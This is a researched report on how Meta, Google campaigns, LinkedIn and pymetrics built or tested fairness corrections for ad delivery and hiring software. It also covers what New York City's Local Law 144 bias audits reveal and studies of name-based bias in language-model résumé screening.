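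The wording leaves this loophole, but that doesn't show that Meta used it. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, describes VRS as operating on all housing ads. Guidehouse's figures also suggest that Meta didn't neglect larger ads, because coverage by race at the 10% limit was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% when smaller ads were included. Meta could still have neglected the few ads with a million impressions or more. Guidehouse could have checked by adding up the impressions of the ads that missed the limit, and Imana and colleagues recommend that reviewers do so.

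The government's complaint covered race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but VRS measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. If Meta's predictions steered ads for small flats away from parents, VRS would not detect it. Ebadolahi adds that VRS doesn't protect people who face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. Meta could, for example, balance an ad by sex and by race while showing it to few Black women.

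### The paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ads with and without it. Meta applies VRS to any ad the advertiser declares as housing, and can reject a real housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. The researchers therefore used ads unrelated to housing and ran each one twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared.

The researchers chose six ads whose delivery was likely to be skewed without VRS. One was for a hair product and another was for golf, which are stereotypically associated with Black women and white men, respectively. Two were for universities and came from the researchers' earlier audit of education ads, and two were for insurance and financial products.

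Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. Testing six ads separately for race and gender, with three different audiences for each test, produced 36 pairs.

VRS clearly reduced racial skew. The variance was above 10% in all 18 race comparisons without VRS, which brought it below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. There was much less gender skew to correct, since the variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender comparisons even without VRS.

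The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with VRS. This is partly circular, because ads tend to be close to an average calculated from them. But two findings support the result. Meta matched the uploaded lists to more white accounts than Black ones, so the real audience was about 43% Black, almost the same as the 42% estimated from delivery. Ads as different as those for hair products and golf also reached similar racial mixes, which would be unlikely if VRS had no effect.

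Across the 36 pairs, VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These figures largely measure the same loss, because an advertiser who reaches a tenth fewer people on the same budget pays about a ninth more per person. To reach as many people as before, a landlord would have to spend roughly $560 instead of $500. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changes their bids or costs, so the landlord wouldn't know why the ad had become more expensive.

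Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six comparisons that used the hair-product ad. In four, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, without a matching gain for the other. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixes an error in the original's results for men. In all six comparisons, VRS was reducing delivery to the group that had been getting more of the ad, either Black users or women. Missing a hair-product ad does little harm, but if an ad for affordable flats had reached mostly Black users, VRS would have shifted its delivery away from them too.

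The study has several limits:

- **Other changes.** Declaring an ad as housing also brings it under Meta's rules for that category, and the company may treat such ads differently in ways that outsiders can't see. Some of the extra cost could have another cause.
- **Separate audiences.** The researchers showed the two versions of each ad to different people so that the ads would not bid against each other. One audience may have faced tougher competition from other advertisers, though repeating each test on three audiences reduces that risk.
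- **Small, short campaigns.** VRS took a few hours to start working, which is a large part of a 24-hour test. Campaigns that run for weeks may have lower or higher costs.
- **Few groups and one state.** The tests covered Black, white, male and female users in North Carolina, and no real housing ads.

The evidence that Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduced racial skew is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much reach was lost. The evidence on levelling down is the weakest, because it comes from one ad.

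### Ads declared as employment or credit

The results were worse for job ads. Meta extended VRS to employment and credit ads voluntarily, so the settlement's targets and the reviewer's checks didn't apply to them. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad on three audiences, this time declaring it as an employment or credit ad.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
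|---|---|
| Not in any special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit versions remained more than ten points away from the estimated eligible ratio. If VRS acted on them at all, it removed only a small part of the skew. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta held these ads to looser standards than housing ads, and they call on the company to publish its targets.

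The test was limited to one ad, for a product unrelated to work, and three audiences. VRS might perform better on real job ads, which could have less skew to start with. But declaring the same ad as housing removed most of the skew in all three runs, so the system was able to correct it. An employer should not assume that Meta's correction gives its vacancies a balanced audience, particularly as nobody outside Meta reviews the results.

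In January 2025 Meta replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, according to its developer page *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*. Advertisers in the new category face audience restrictions similar to those for housing and employment. Imana and colleagues understood that Meta would apply VRS to these ads too.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser or platform can also balance an audience by splitting the budget among separate campaigns for each group. The software then can't spend most of the money on the groups that are cheaper to reach.

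The earlier auction in which rival advertisers pay more to reach women shows how this works. The ad is worth 4 cents for everyone, the best rival ad is worth up to 10 cents for men and up to 16 cents for women, and one campaign reaches 400 men and 250 women. Suppose the winner pays just enough to beat the best rival ad. The campaign then costs $13, which an advertiser could also spend in two other ways:

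| How the advertiser spends $13 | Spent on men | Spent on women | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign for everyone | $8.00 | $5.00 | 400 | 250 | 650 |
| Two campaigns, equal budgets | $6.50 | $6.50 | 361 | 285 | 646 |
| Two campaigns, budgets set for equal reach | $5.00 | $8.00 | 316 | 316 | 632 |

Equal budgets narrow the gap but don't close it, because women cost more to reach. To reach equal numbers of women and men, the advertiser has to spend more on women and reaches slightly fewer people overall. Some loss of reach is therefore normal when one group costs more to reach. The loss is under 3% in this example, but it would be bigger if the difference in price were larger.

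Imana and colleagues compared budget splitting with VRS in another 36 tests, using the same six ads. They split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS alongside. In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in each group and cost less per person. They conclude that much of the loss under VRS comes from how Meta built it and wasn't necessary to meet the settlement's goals. They don't present an equal split as a complete solution, because equal spending may not produce equal impressions.

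Few advertisers could use the method for housing, job or credit ads, because US advertisers can't target these by demographic group on the big platforms and most don't know their customers' race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split the budgets itself. Meta already estimates race for VRS and offers tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget among campaigns. Advertisers could also understand a split budget more easily than a hidden change to thousands of bids.

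### A budget split on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried splitting the budget for the state agency's Google Search ads for small businesses, described earlier. The agency ran one campaign set to maximize clicks and another set to maximize conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender alone. The researchers didn't want to exclude these users from information about public services, so they alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In one pair, a campaign for women ran alongside one for men and users of unknown gender. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside one for women and users of unknown gender. The two campaigns in each pair split the budget equally. The researchers ran the new campaigns for six weeks in early 2025 and compared them with 31 weeks of the original campaigns from 2024.

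The table shows men's share of the impressions that went to users with a known gender. The agency's goal was 0.5.

| Google's instructions | Original campaign | One gender only | One gender plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise clicks | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.547 |
| Maximise conversions | 0.486 | 0.526 | 0.494 |

In the campaign for clicks, targeting one gender at a time removed more than half of the skew. At the scale of the original campaign, that would mean showing the ads to over 4,000 more women. Including unknown users barely changed the skew, from 0.550 to 0.547, which is equivalent to showing the ads to about 400 more women. That small change could be chance, because the 99% confidence interval for the new skew (0.533 to 0.561) includes the original value.

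The campaign for conversions had been slightly skewed towards women. Single-gender targeting overcorrected and skewed it towards men, while including unknown users brought it close to parity. Corpus and Koenecke describe including unknown users as a useful middle ground, but it did little for the clicks campaign, which had the clear problem.

Nearly equal spending also failed to produce equal delivery, as in the auction example. In the single-gender campaigns for clicks, 49.9% of the money was spent on men, but men received 52.2% of the impressions because women cost more to reach. An agency that wanted equal delivery would have to keep checking prices and moving money between the campaigns.

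Both versions of the split cost more per 1,000 impressions than the original campaign. Targeting one gender alone cost the most, and including users of unknown gender reduced the extra cost. Imana and colleagues found a budget split cheaper than VRS, which is consistent with this result because Corpus and Koenecke compared the split with no correction at all. A public agency with a fixed budget has to decide how many views it will give up for a more balanced audience.

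One weakness of the comparison is that the split campaigns ran after the original ones and at a different time of year, so changes in competition or in who was searching could explain some of the difference. The gender of unknown users could also change the result. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possible gender mixes for these users, including one with 58% men, and under most of them the split with unknown users was still closer to 0.5 than the original.

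### Is VRS still running?

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court's power to enforce it and Meta's duty under it to operate VRS, meet the coverage targets and pay a reviewer. The public record doesn't show whether Meta has kept the system.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024 and updated that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025. The page has no results for the five later reporting periods that should have ended before the settlement did. The case listing on the legal news site Law360, *United States Of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), shows no coverage after January 2023.

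Meta updated its developer page three days before the settlement expired. The page still lists the special ad categories and their audience restrictions but doesn't mention VRS. In a paper for a conference held the same week, Corpus and Koenecke describe VRS as a working system, but this is weak evidence because they didn't test it. They also say it adjusts for age and began in 2024, while the court papers cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity and require it to start in January 2023.

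Meta has some reasons to keep VRS. It built the system for housing ads and then chose to extend it, and the settlement never prevented private plaintiffs from suing over discriminatory delivery. But VRS makes ads less efficient for Meta's customers, and the Justice Department, which negotiated the settlement, now opposes disparate-impact claims.

Advertisers probably wouldn't notice if Meta switched VRS off, because Meta never reported the adjustments to them. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired test, which had a total budget of $1,440 for 36 pairs of ads.

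## What happened when hiring platforms built fairness corrections into their products?

Meta's correction changes who sees an ad. LinkedIn and pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with computer games, built corrections into the software that later influences which people a recruiter considers. Both companies have the model and the demographic data that most toolkit users lack.

### Re-ranking a list of candidates

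LinkedIn Recruiter, a paid service, uses a model to score and rank the members who match a recruiter's search. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn's matching algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or reply to a recruiter. Men often pursue new jobs more aggressively, so the system referred more men than women. LinkedIn then built a second program to counteract this bias.

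Geyik and colleagues describe the correction LinkedIn made to Recruiter searches. It leaves the scores alone and changes only the order of the list, in four steps:

1. The software counts the men and women, as LinkedIn infers their gender, among everyone who matches the search. Their shares become the targets.
2. For each position in the list, starting at the top, it multiplies each target by the position number and rounds down. The result is the minimum number of men and women who should have appeared by then.
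3. If one gender would fall below its minimum, the software places that gender's best-scoring remaining candidate.
4. Otherwise it places the best-scoring remaining candidate of either gender, unless that would exceed the gender's maximum, which is the same product rounded up.

A real list shows the effect. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, collected search results from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire freelancers for odd jobs. In one list of ten, the seven men all scored higher than the three women. The researchers set the target for women at 42%, their share of TaskRabbit's workers. Applying the four steps gives this order:

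| Position | Minimum number of women so far | Original list | Re-ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.777 | Man, 0.777 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.776 | Man, 0.776 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.724 | Woman, 0.689 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.724 | Man, 0.724 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 0.719 | Woman, 0.680 |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 0.695 | Man, 0.724 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 0.691 | Man, 0.719 |
| 8 | 3 | Woman, 0.689 | Woman, 0.679 |
| 9 | 3 | Woman, 0.680 | Man, 0.695 |
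| 10 | 4 | Woman, 0.679 | Man, 0.691 |

The women move from the bottom three places to third, fifth and eighth, while the lowest-scoring man drops from seventh to tenth. The tenth place should go to a fourth woman, but there are only three, so the software puts a man there.

The target matters as much as the procedure. LinkedIn bases it on the people who match the search, in effect treating all of them as qualified. If women made up 30% of the matches, as they do in this list, the re-ranking would place them fourth, seventh and tenth. A recruiter who adds a requirement that few women meet also lowers the target, so the re-ranked list will include a smaller share of women.

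Geyik and colleagues proved that this procedure always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups. With four or more, such as combinations of gender and race, two groups can be due the same position, so one misses its minimum. They also published a version that works for any number of groups, but LinkedIn launched the simpler one, for gender only.

### The live test

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, randomly assigning half to the re-ranked lists and half to the original order.

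| Measure | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

The test in the first row is strict. A list counts as representative only if each gender has at least its minimum number at every position, so a single shortfall fails it. The skew better shows the size of the problem. A skew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, for example 31 of the top 100 places instead of 40. After re-ranking, it had about 99%.

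These gains show that the software worked as LinkedIn designed it to, since it builds each list to meet the targets. Recruiters also contacted as many people as before and got as many positive replies, which is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

LinkedIn did not report whether women received more of the messages. The total number of messages could have stayed the same whether women received 30% or 40% of them. LinkedIn also did not report who got an interview or a job. As Sühr and colleagues point out, the test evaluated business measures but not whether outcomes became more equal.

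### What LinkedIn's own toolkit adds

LinkedIn released its fairness toolkit, LiFT, two years after the test. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi (2020) explain in *LiFT* that existing toolkits ran on a single machine and could not handle LinkedIn's data. LiFT spreads the work across many machines. It compares the mix of groups in the training data with a reference mix chosen by the user, and compares a model's errors across groups. It also runs permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one.

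LinkedIn first used LiFT on three models, checking each by gender and country:

- **A safety model trained on 28 million records.** LiFT flagged a bias against members of unknown gender in one country. The cause was poor data, since LinkedIn had gender labels for very few members there.
- **A safety model trained on 3.5 million records.** The share of true cases that the model caught differed by gender. LinkedIn required a fixed high precision and base rates differed, so some gap was unavoidable. The company accepted it because human reviewers dealt with the cases the model missed.
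- **A ranking model for the jobs service, trained on 23 million records.** It separated relevant from irrelevant results about equally well for each gender and country. A model can do that and still show senior jobs mainly to men, if past clicks followed that pattern.

According to the paper, these checks led LinkedIn to examine its data and choice of metric more closely, but not to change a product. LinkedIn re-ranked recruiter searches with separate software that was already running when LiFT appeared. LiFT also has no built-in metrics for ranked lists, so users have to write their own code to measure skew with it. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi mention representative top results only as one of several possible meanings of a fair ranking.

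At this scale, calculating the toolkit's fairness metrics took about a tenth of the computing resources needed to score the test data, and far less than training. Matching records to a separate file of members' protected attributes took about half of the time spent on the metrics.

### Does a balanced list change who gets picked?

Sühr and colleagues tested how the order of candidates affects whom employers choose, which LinkedIn's trial had not measured. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, for moving help, event staffing and shopping, and chose four people from each list in order of preference. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's original order, some a random order and some the order produced by LinkedIn's procedure. Every list had seven men and three women, so women would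 make up 30% of the choices if they were chosen in proportion to their numbers.

| Job | Order of the list | Women among first choices | Women among all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | Original | 10.3% | 23.3% |
| | Random | 22.0% | 27.3% |
| | Re-ranked | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | Original | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| | Random | 22.3% | 30.5% |
| | Re-ranked | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | Original | 20.7% | 28.5% |
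| | Random | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| | Re-ranked | 27.8% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking greatly increased the share of women among first choices, but across all four choices it added only two to five women per 100 people chosen. The first choice matters most when a job has one opening. A random order produced more than half of the first-choice gain in each job, so much of the benefit came from no longer placing women near the bottom.

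The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates' records. Men and women had similar records in the list worked through above, and when participants chose movers from it, re-ranking raised women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6%, still well short of 30%. In another list, the men had completed far more jobs, and women's share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third list, where the women had strong records, participants already chose women more than 40% of the time, and re-ranking made little difference.

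Participants' own preferences limited how much the order of candidates affected their choices. After allowing for candidates' records and positions in the list, participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing. Some said they knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. When the researchers swapped the genders in the lists so that men were the minority, re-ranking raised men's share of the choices.

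The participants were not professional recruiters, earned $0.85 for about six minutes' work, and saw only a few facts about each candidate. The researchers also picked lists in which women ranked low, because re-ranking could do little for a list that was already balanced. The results therefore show what can happen when women start near the bottom, not an average effect. But all ten candidates fitted on one page, whereas a LinkedIn recruiter sees 25 people per page and may never open the fourth page, so moving someone up from position 90 could matter more than any change in this experiment.

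### Is LinkedIn's correction still in use?

LinkedIn announced another feature, Diversity Nudges, in August 2022. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) describes the nudges as pop-up messages that give recruiters the ratio of men to women in a search and suggest skills, locations or companies to add. In a demonstration reported in HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DEI recruiting tool* (2022), a search for software engineers returned 20% women, and adding a location raised the share to 35%.

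The re-ranking target depends on the share of women among the matches, which nudges are meant to raise. If 20% of the matches are women, re-ranking guarantees five women among the first 25 results, and if 35% are, it guarantees eight. But recruiters can ignore nudges, and one demonstration doesn't show how often they accept the suggestions. In its announcement, *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, LinkedIn also claims to have "always done our best to provide representative results" in Recruiter.

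*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader company framework that separates equal treatment by AI models from equity in the product as a whole. A model can treat women and men equally, in that its predictions are equally reliable for both, while the product built on it still gives women less visibility. Under this division, re-ranking to reach a target share looks more like a product decision than a test of the model.

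The most direct evidence on LinkedIn's current system comes from an outside study, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's permission. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn's recruiting tool that costs $170 a month, because the full product is practically inaccessible to independent researchers. They inferred gender from first names, and these labels matched manual checks 95% of the time.

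Women were under-represented among the first 25 results in nearly every search where the researchers could see most or all of the list. The gap mostly disappeared by about position 75 to 100. For 12 searches with almost complete lists, the researchers calculated the skew measure that LinkedIn had reported, using cut-offs of 25, 50, 75 and 100. It was significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011 at every cut-off. Women remained below their share in the top ranks even after the researchers allowed for short lists being unable to match a target exactly.

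Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some demographic correction, because the gaps shrink further down the list. This is weak evidence, since gaps must shrink towards the end of any list, whatever its order. If a search returns 150 people, the first 150 results contain exactly the overall share of women. Six of the eight complete lists they collected for this purpose had fewer than 200 people.

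The shortfall at the top is harder to reconcile with the published procedure, which would keep each gender within one person of its target at every position. LinkedIn may have changed or dropped the re-ranking, or it may work differently in Recruiter Lite, which hides people outside the user's extended network. Random errors in the gender labels are a less likely explanation, because they would not consistently put women behind. The researchers also wrote their own searches, some with help from a language model, and these may differ from what recruiters type, while LinkedIn's 2018 average covered searches by real customers.

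The audit also found a problem that LinkedIn's published measures don't cover. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points. The researchers could not tell whether people had left the list because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reshuffled it. They never saw a Diversity Nudge in their searches.

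LinkedIn has recently studied how to measure gaps by race, which the 2018 correction did not cover. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), only about 6% of US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Those who did may differ from other members, and statistical adjustments got the direction of bias right but not reliably its size. Behzad and colleagues describe LinkedIn's alternative, which estimates race from surname, location and the survey, encrypts the estimates, and discards them after adding up the totals. This protects members' privacy, but it also means LinkedIn can't use the estimates to re-rank anyone.

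### How pymetrics filters its models

Applicants to a pymetrics client play twelve short games based on psychological studies, which measure traits such as memory and attitude to risk. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company builds a model for each client:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the client's best performers in the job play the games.
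2. An algorithm learns what distinguishes their play from that of a comparison group drawn from pymetrics' database. It receives no information on race or sex.
3. The company tests the model on a separate group, typically over 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex.
4. It calculates impact ratios by sex and across five racial and ethnic groups, at two cut-offs, which pass the top 50% and the top 30% of scores.
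5. If any ratio is below 0.8, the company searches for another combination of game measurements.

For example, pymetrics might drop a game measurement on which one group tends to score lower. If no combination of measurements is both fair and accurate enough, the company may ask the client to reconsider which employees count as top performers, or abandon the model.

Pymetrics applies the same cutoff to everyone, unlike LinkedIn's re-ranking and the group thresholds in the toolkits. It uses demographic data only to choose among models, which avoids the most obvious conflict with the 1991 ban on separate cutoffs by race or sex. The chosen model may be less accurate, because pymetrics sometimes has to pass over the model that predicts best.

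In 2018 pymetrics released its testing code as audit-AI. A product lead said the company had a responsibility to help others build such technology well (InfoQ, 2018). The audit-AI documentation lists the four-fifths rule, several significance tests and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares groups within each region or period before combining the results. This guards against misleading totals like those in the Berkeley admissions data. The search for a fairer model remains proprietary, so employers can use audit-AI to detect a gap but not to close it.

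### What the pymetrics audit could confirm

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited the process in summer 2020. The company gave them access that few outside auditors of hiring software have had, including its source code, internal documents and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists build models. One notebook contained the full data from a completed client project. The auditors also watched a data scientist build and release a model.

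The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not feed race or sex into the models. They then acted as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated data on top performers, but could not get a biased model past the tests. The software did not stop data scientists from releasing a model without running the tests. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

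The auditors also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. The company filled the gaps with typical values, which could have distorted the fairness results. The model still passed when the auditors filled the gaps using other methods.

Wilson and colleagues agreed before the audit not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard or check combined groups such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predict job performance or audit the company's later checks on real applicants. They also could not establish whether the 10,000 test players resembled the people who apply for a given job. The audit therefore shows that models met the four-fifths rule on pymetrics' own reference group, but not that real applicants of different races passed at similar rates. By contrast, the LinkedIn auditors could see real lists but not the code that produced them.

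Pymetrics also paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors acknowledged that payment would raise legitimate concerns about their objectivity, and took steps to reduce them. Pymetrics paid the university in full, as a grant, before they delivered any findings. They kept their test methods secret from the company, had the final say on what they published, and put the contract and budget online. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly. The auditors argue that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them.

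Those safeguards protect an audit's findings more than the choice of what it tests. A firm that agrees on the scope in advance can pass an honest audit of what it does best, and pymetrics was audited against the four-fifths rule, which it had already built its process around. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of this kind and the incentives behind them, and warns that fairer hiring is not guaranteed without meaningful standards.

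In a white paper on the website of Harver, a hiring-software company, pymetrics (2023) still said it "proactively" removed bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. Now that the EEOC has voted to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, a screening company that kept doing this would do so by choice, because clients want it, or because of state or local law.

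## Do outside audits show that hiring software has become fairer?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias, including by calculating impact ratios, within the past year. The law applies regardless of what the EEOC does. The audits published so far can't show whether the software has become fairer, because few employers have posted one, most audits lack data on some applicants, and researchers could match only 13 reports from one year to the next.

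### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's rule, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to give applicants a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a résumé score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the rule doesn't apply. One employer can therefore need an audit while another using the same program doesn't.

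The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that scans a résumé bank or invites people to apply. The audit requirement therefore doesn't cover LinkedIn's recruiter searches or Meta's delivery of job ads.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by comparing its selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. The rule takes its racial categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting, so the city may have to redefine them.

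An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors. The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

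New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and employers don't have to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. One of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores "culture fit", has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it.

### A published table, worked by hand

The city's other sample audit covers a tool that screens résumés. These are the four largest racial and ethnic groups in it:

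| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. The calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race whom the tool also assessed, according to a note under the sample. If 50 of them were Black and the tool selected 10 of those 50, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 180/440, or 40.9%, and the ratio would fall to 0.79. If the tool selected 30 of the 50, the ratio would rise to 0.88. Readers can't tell from the published table which ratio is closer to the truth.

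The sample also pools applicants from several employers, which the rule allows even when they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. If one employer passes 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.60, and another passes 150 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, together they pass 400 of each sex. Both could then post an audit with a perfect ratio of 1.00.

When a tool gives scores, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can understate the gap among top scorers. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the men's average slightly higher, so that 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 10% would select about 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.70.

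The smallest groups have the opposite problem, because one person can change the result. The only ratio below 0.8 in the sample is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The table also doesn't show who was qualified, so a lottery would tend to get ratios near 1, while a screen that treats qualified people equally could get a low ratio.

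### How few employers post an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

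A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since it could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit may cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

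New York City has done little to find out more. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department responsible had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

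### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

In the audits that Wright and colleagues had collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below it. Both figures can be true because one audit contains many ratios, 23 in the city's résumé-screening sample. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, most audits would contain at least one that did. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.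 In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's.

Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each ratio and found that 70% could have been below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to one group, which they consider unlikely. If these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

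The city doesn't let auditors fill these gaps by estimating race from names and addresses, as Meta does for its ads. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit could show how the software treats real people.

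In interviews summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's vague terms would let employers choose favourable figures. Some also said that employers had assigned the audit to another of their own departments and called it independent. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

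Detecting a trend would require repeated audits of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers a reader often can't tell whether the software had changed. If a ratio is higher in the later report, the cause could be a better tool, a different pool of applicants or a different choice of dates.

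### Language models that read applications

Local Law 144 audits measure outcomes for real applicants, who differ in many ways besides race and sex. Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by giving a language model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, with one typical of, say, white men and the other of Black women. Any consistent difference in the model's answers must then come from the name.

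Audit results differ even on which group the software favours. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that résumés can be ranked by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

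Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had large language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower scores. The gaps were small, equivalent to a difference of one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired.

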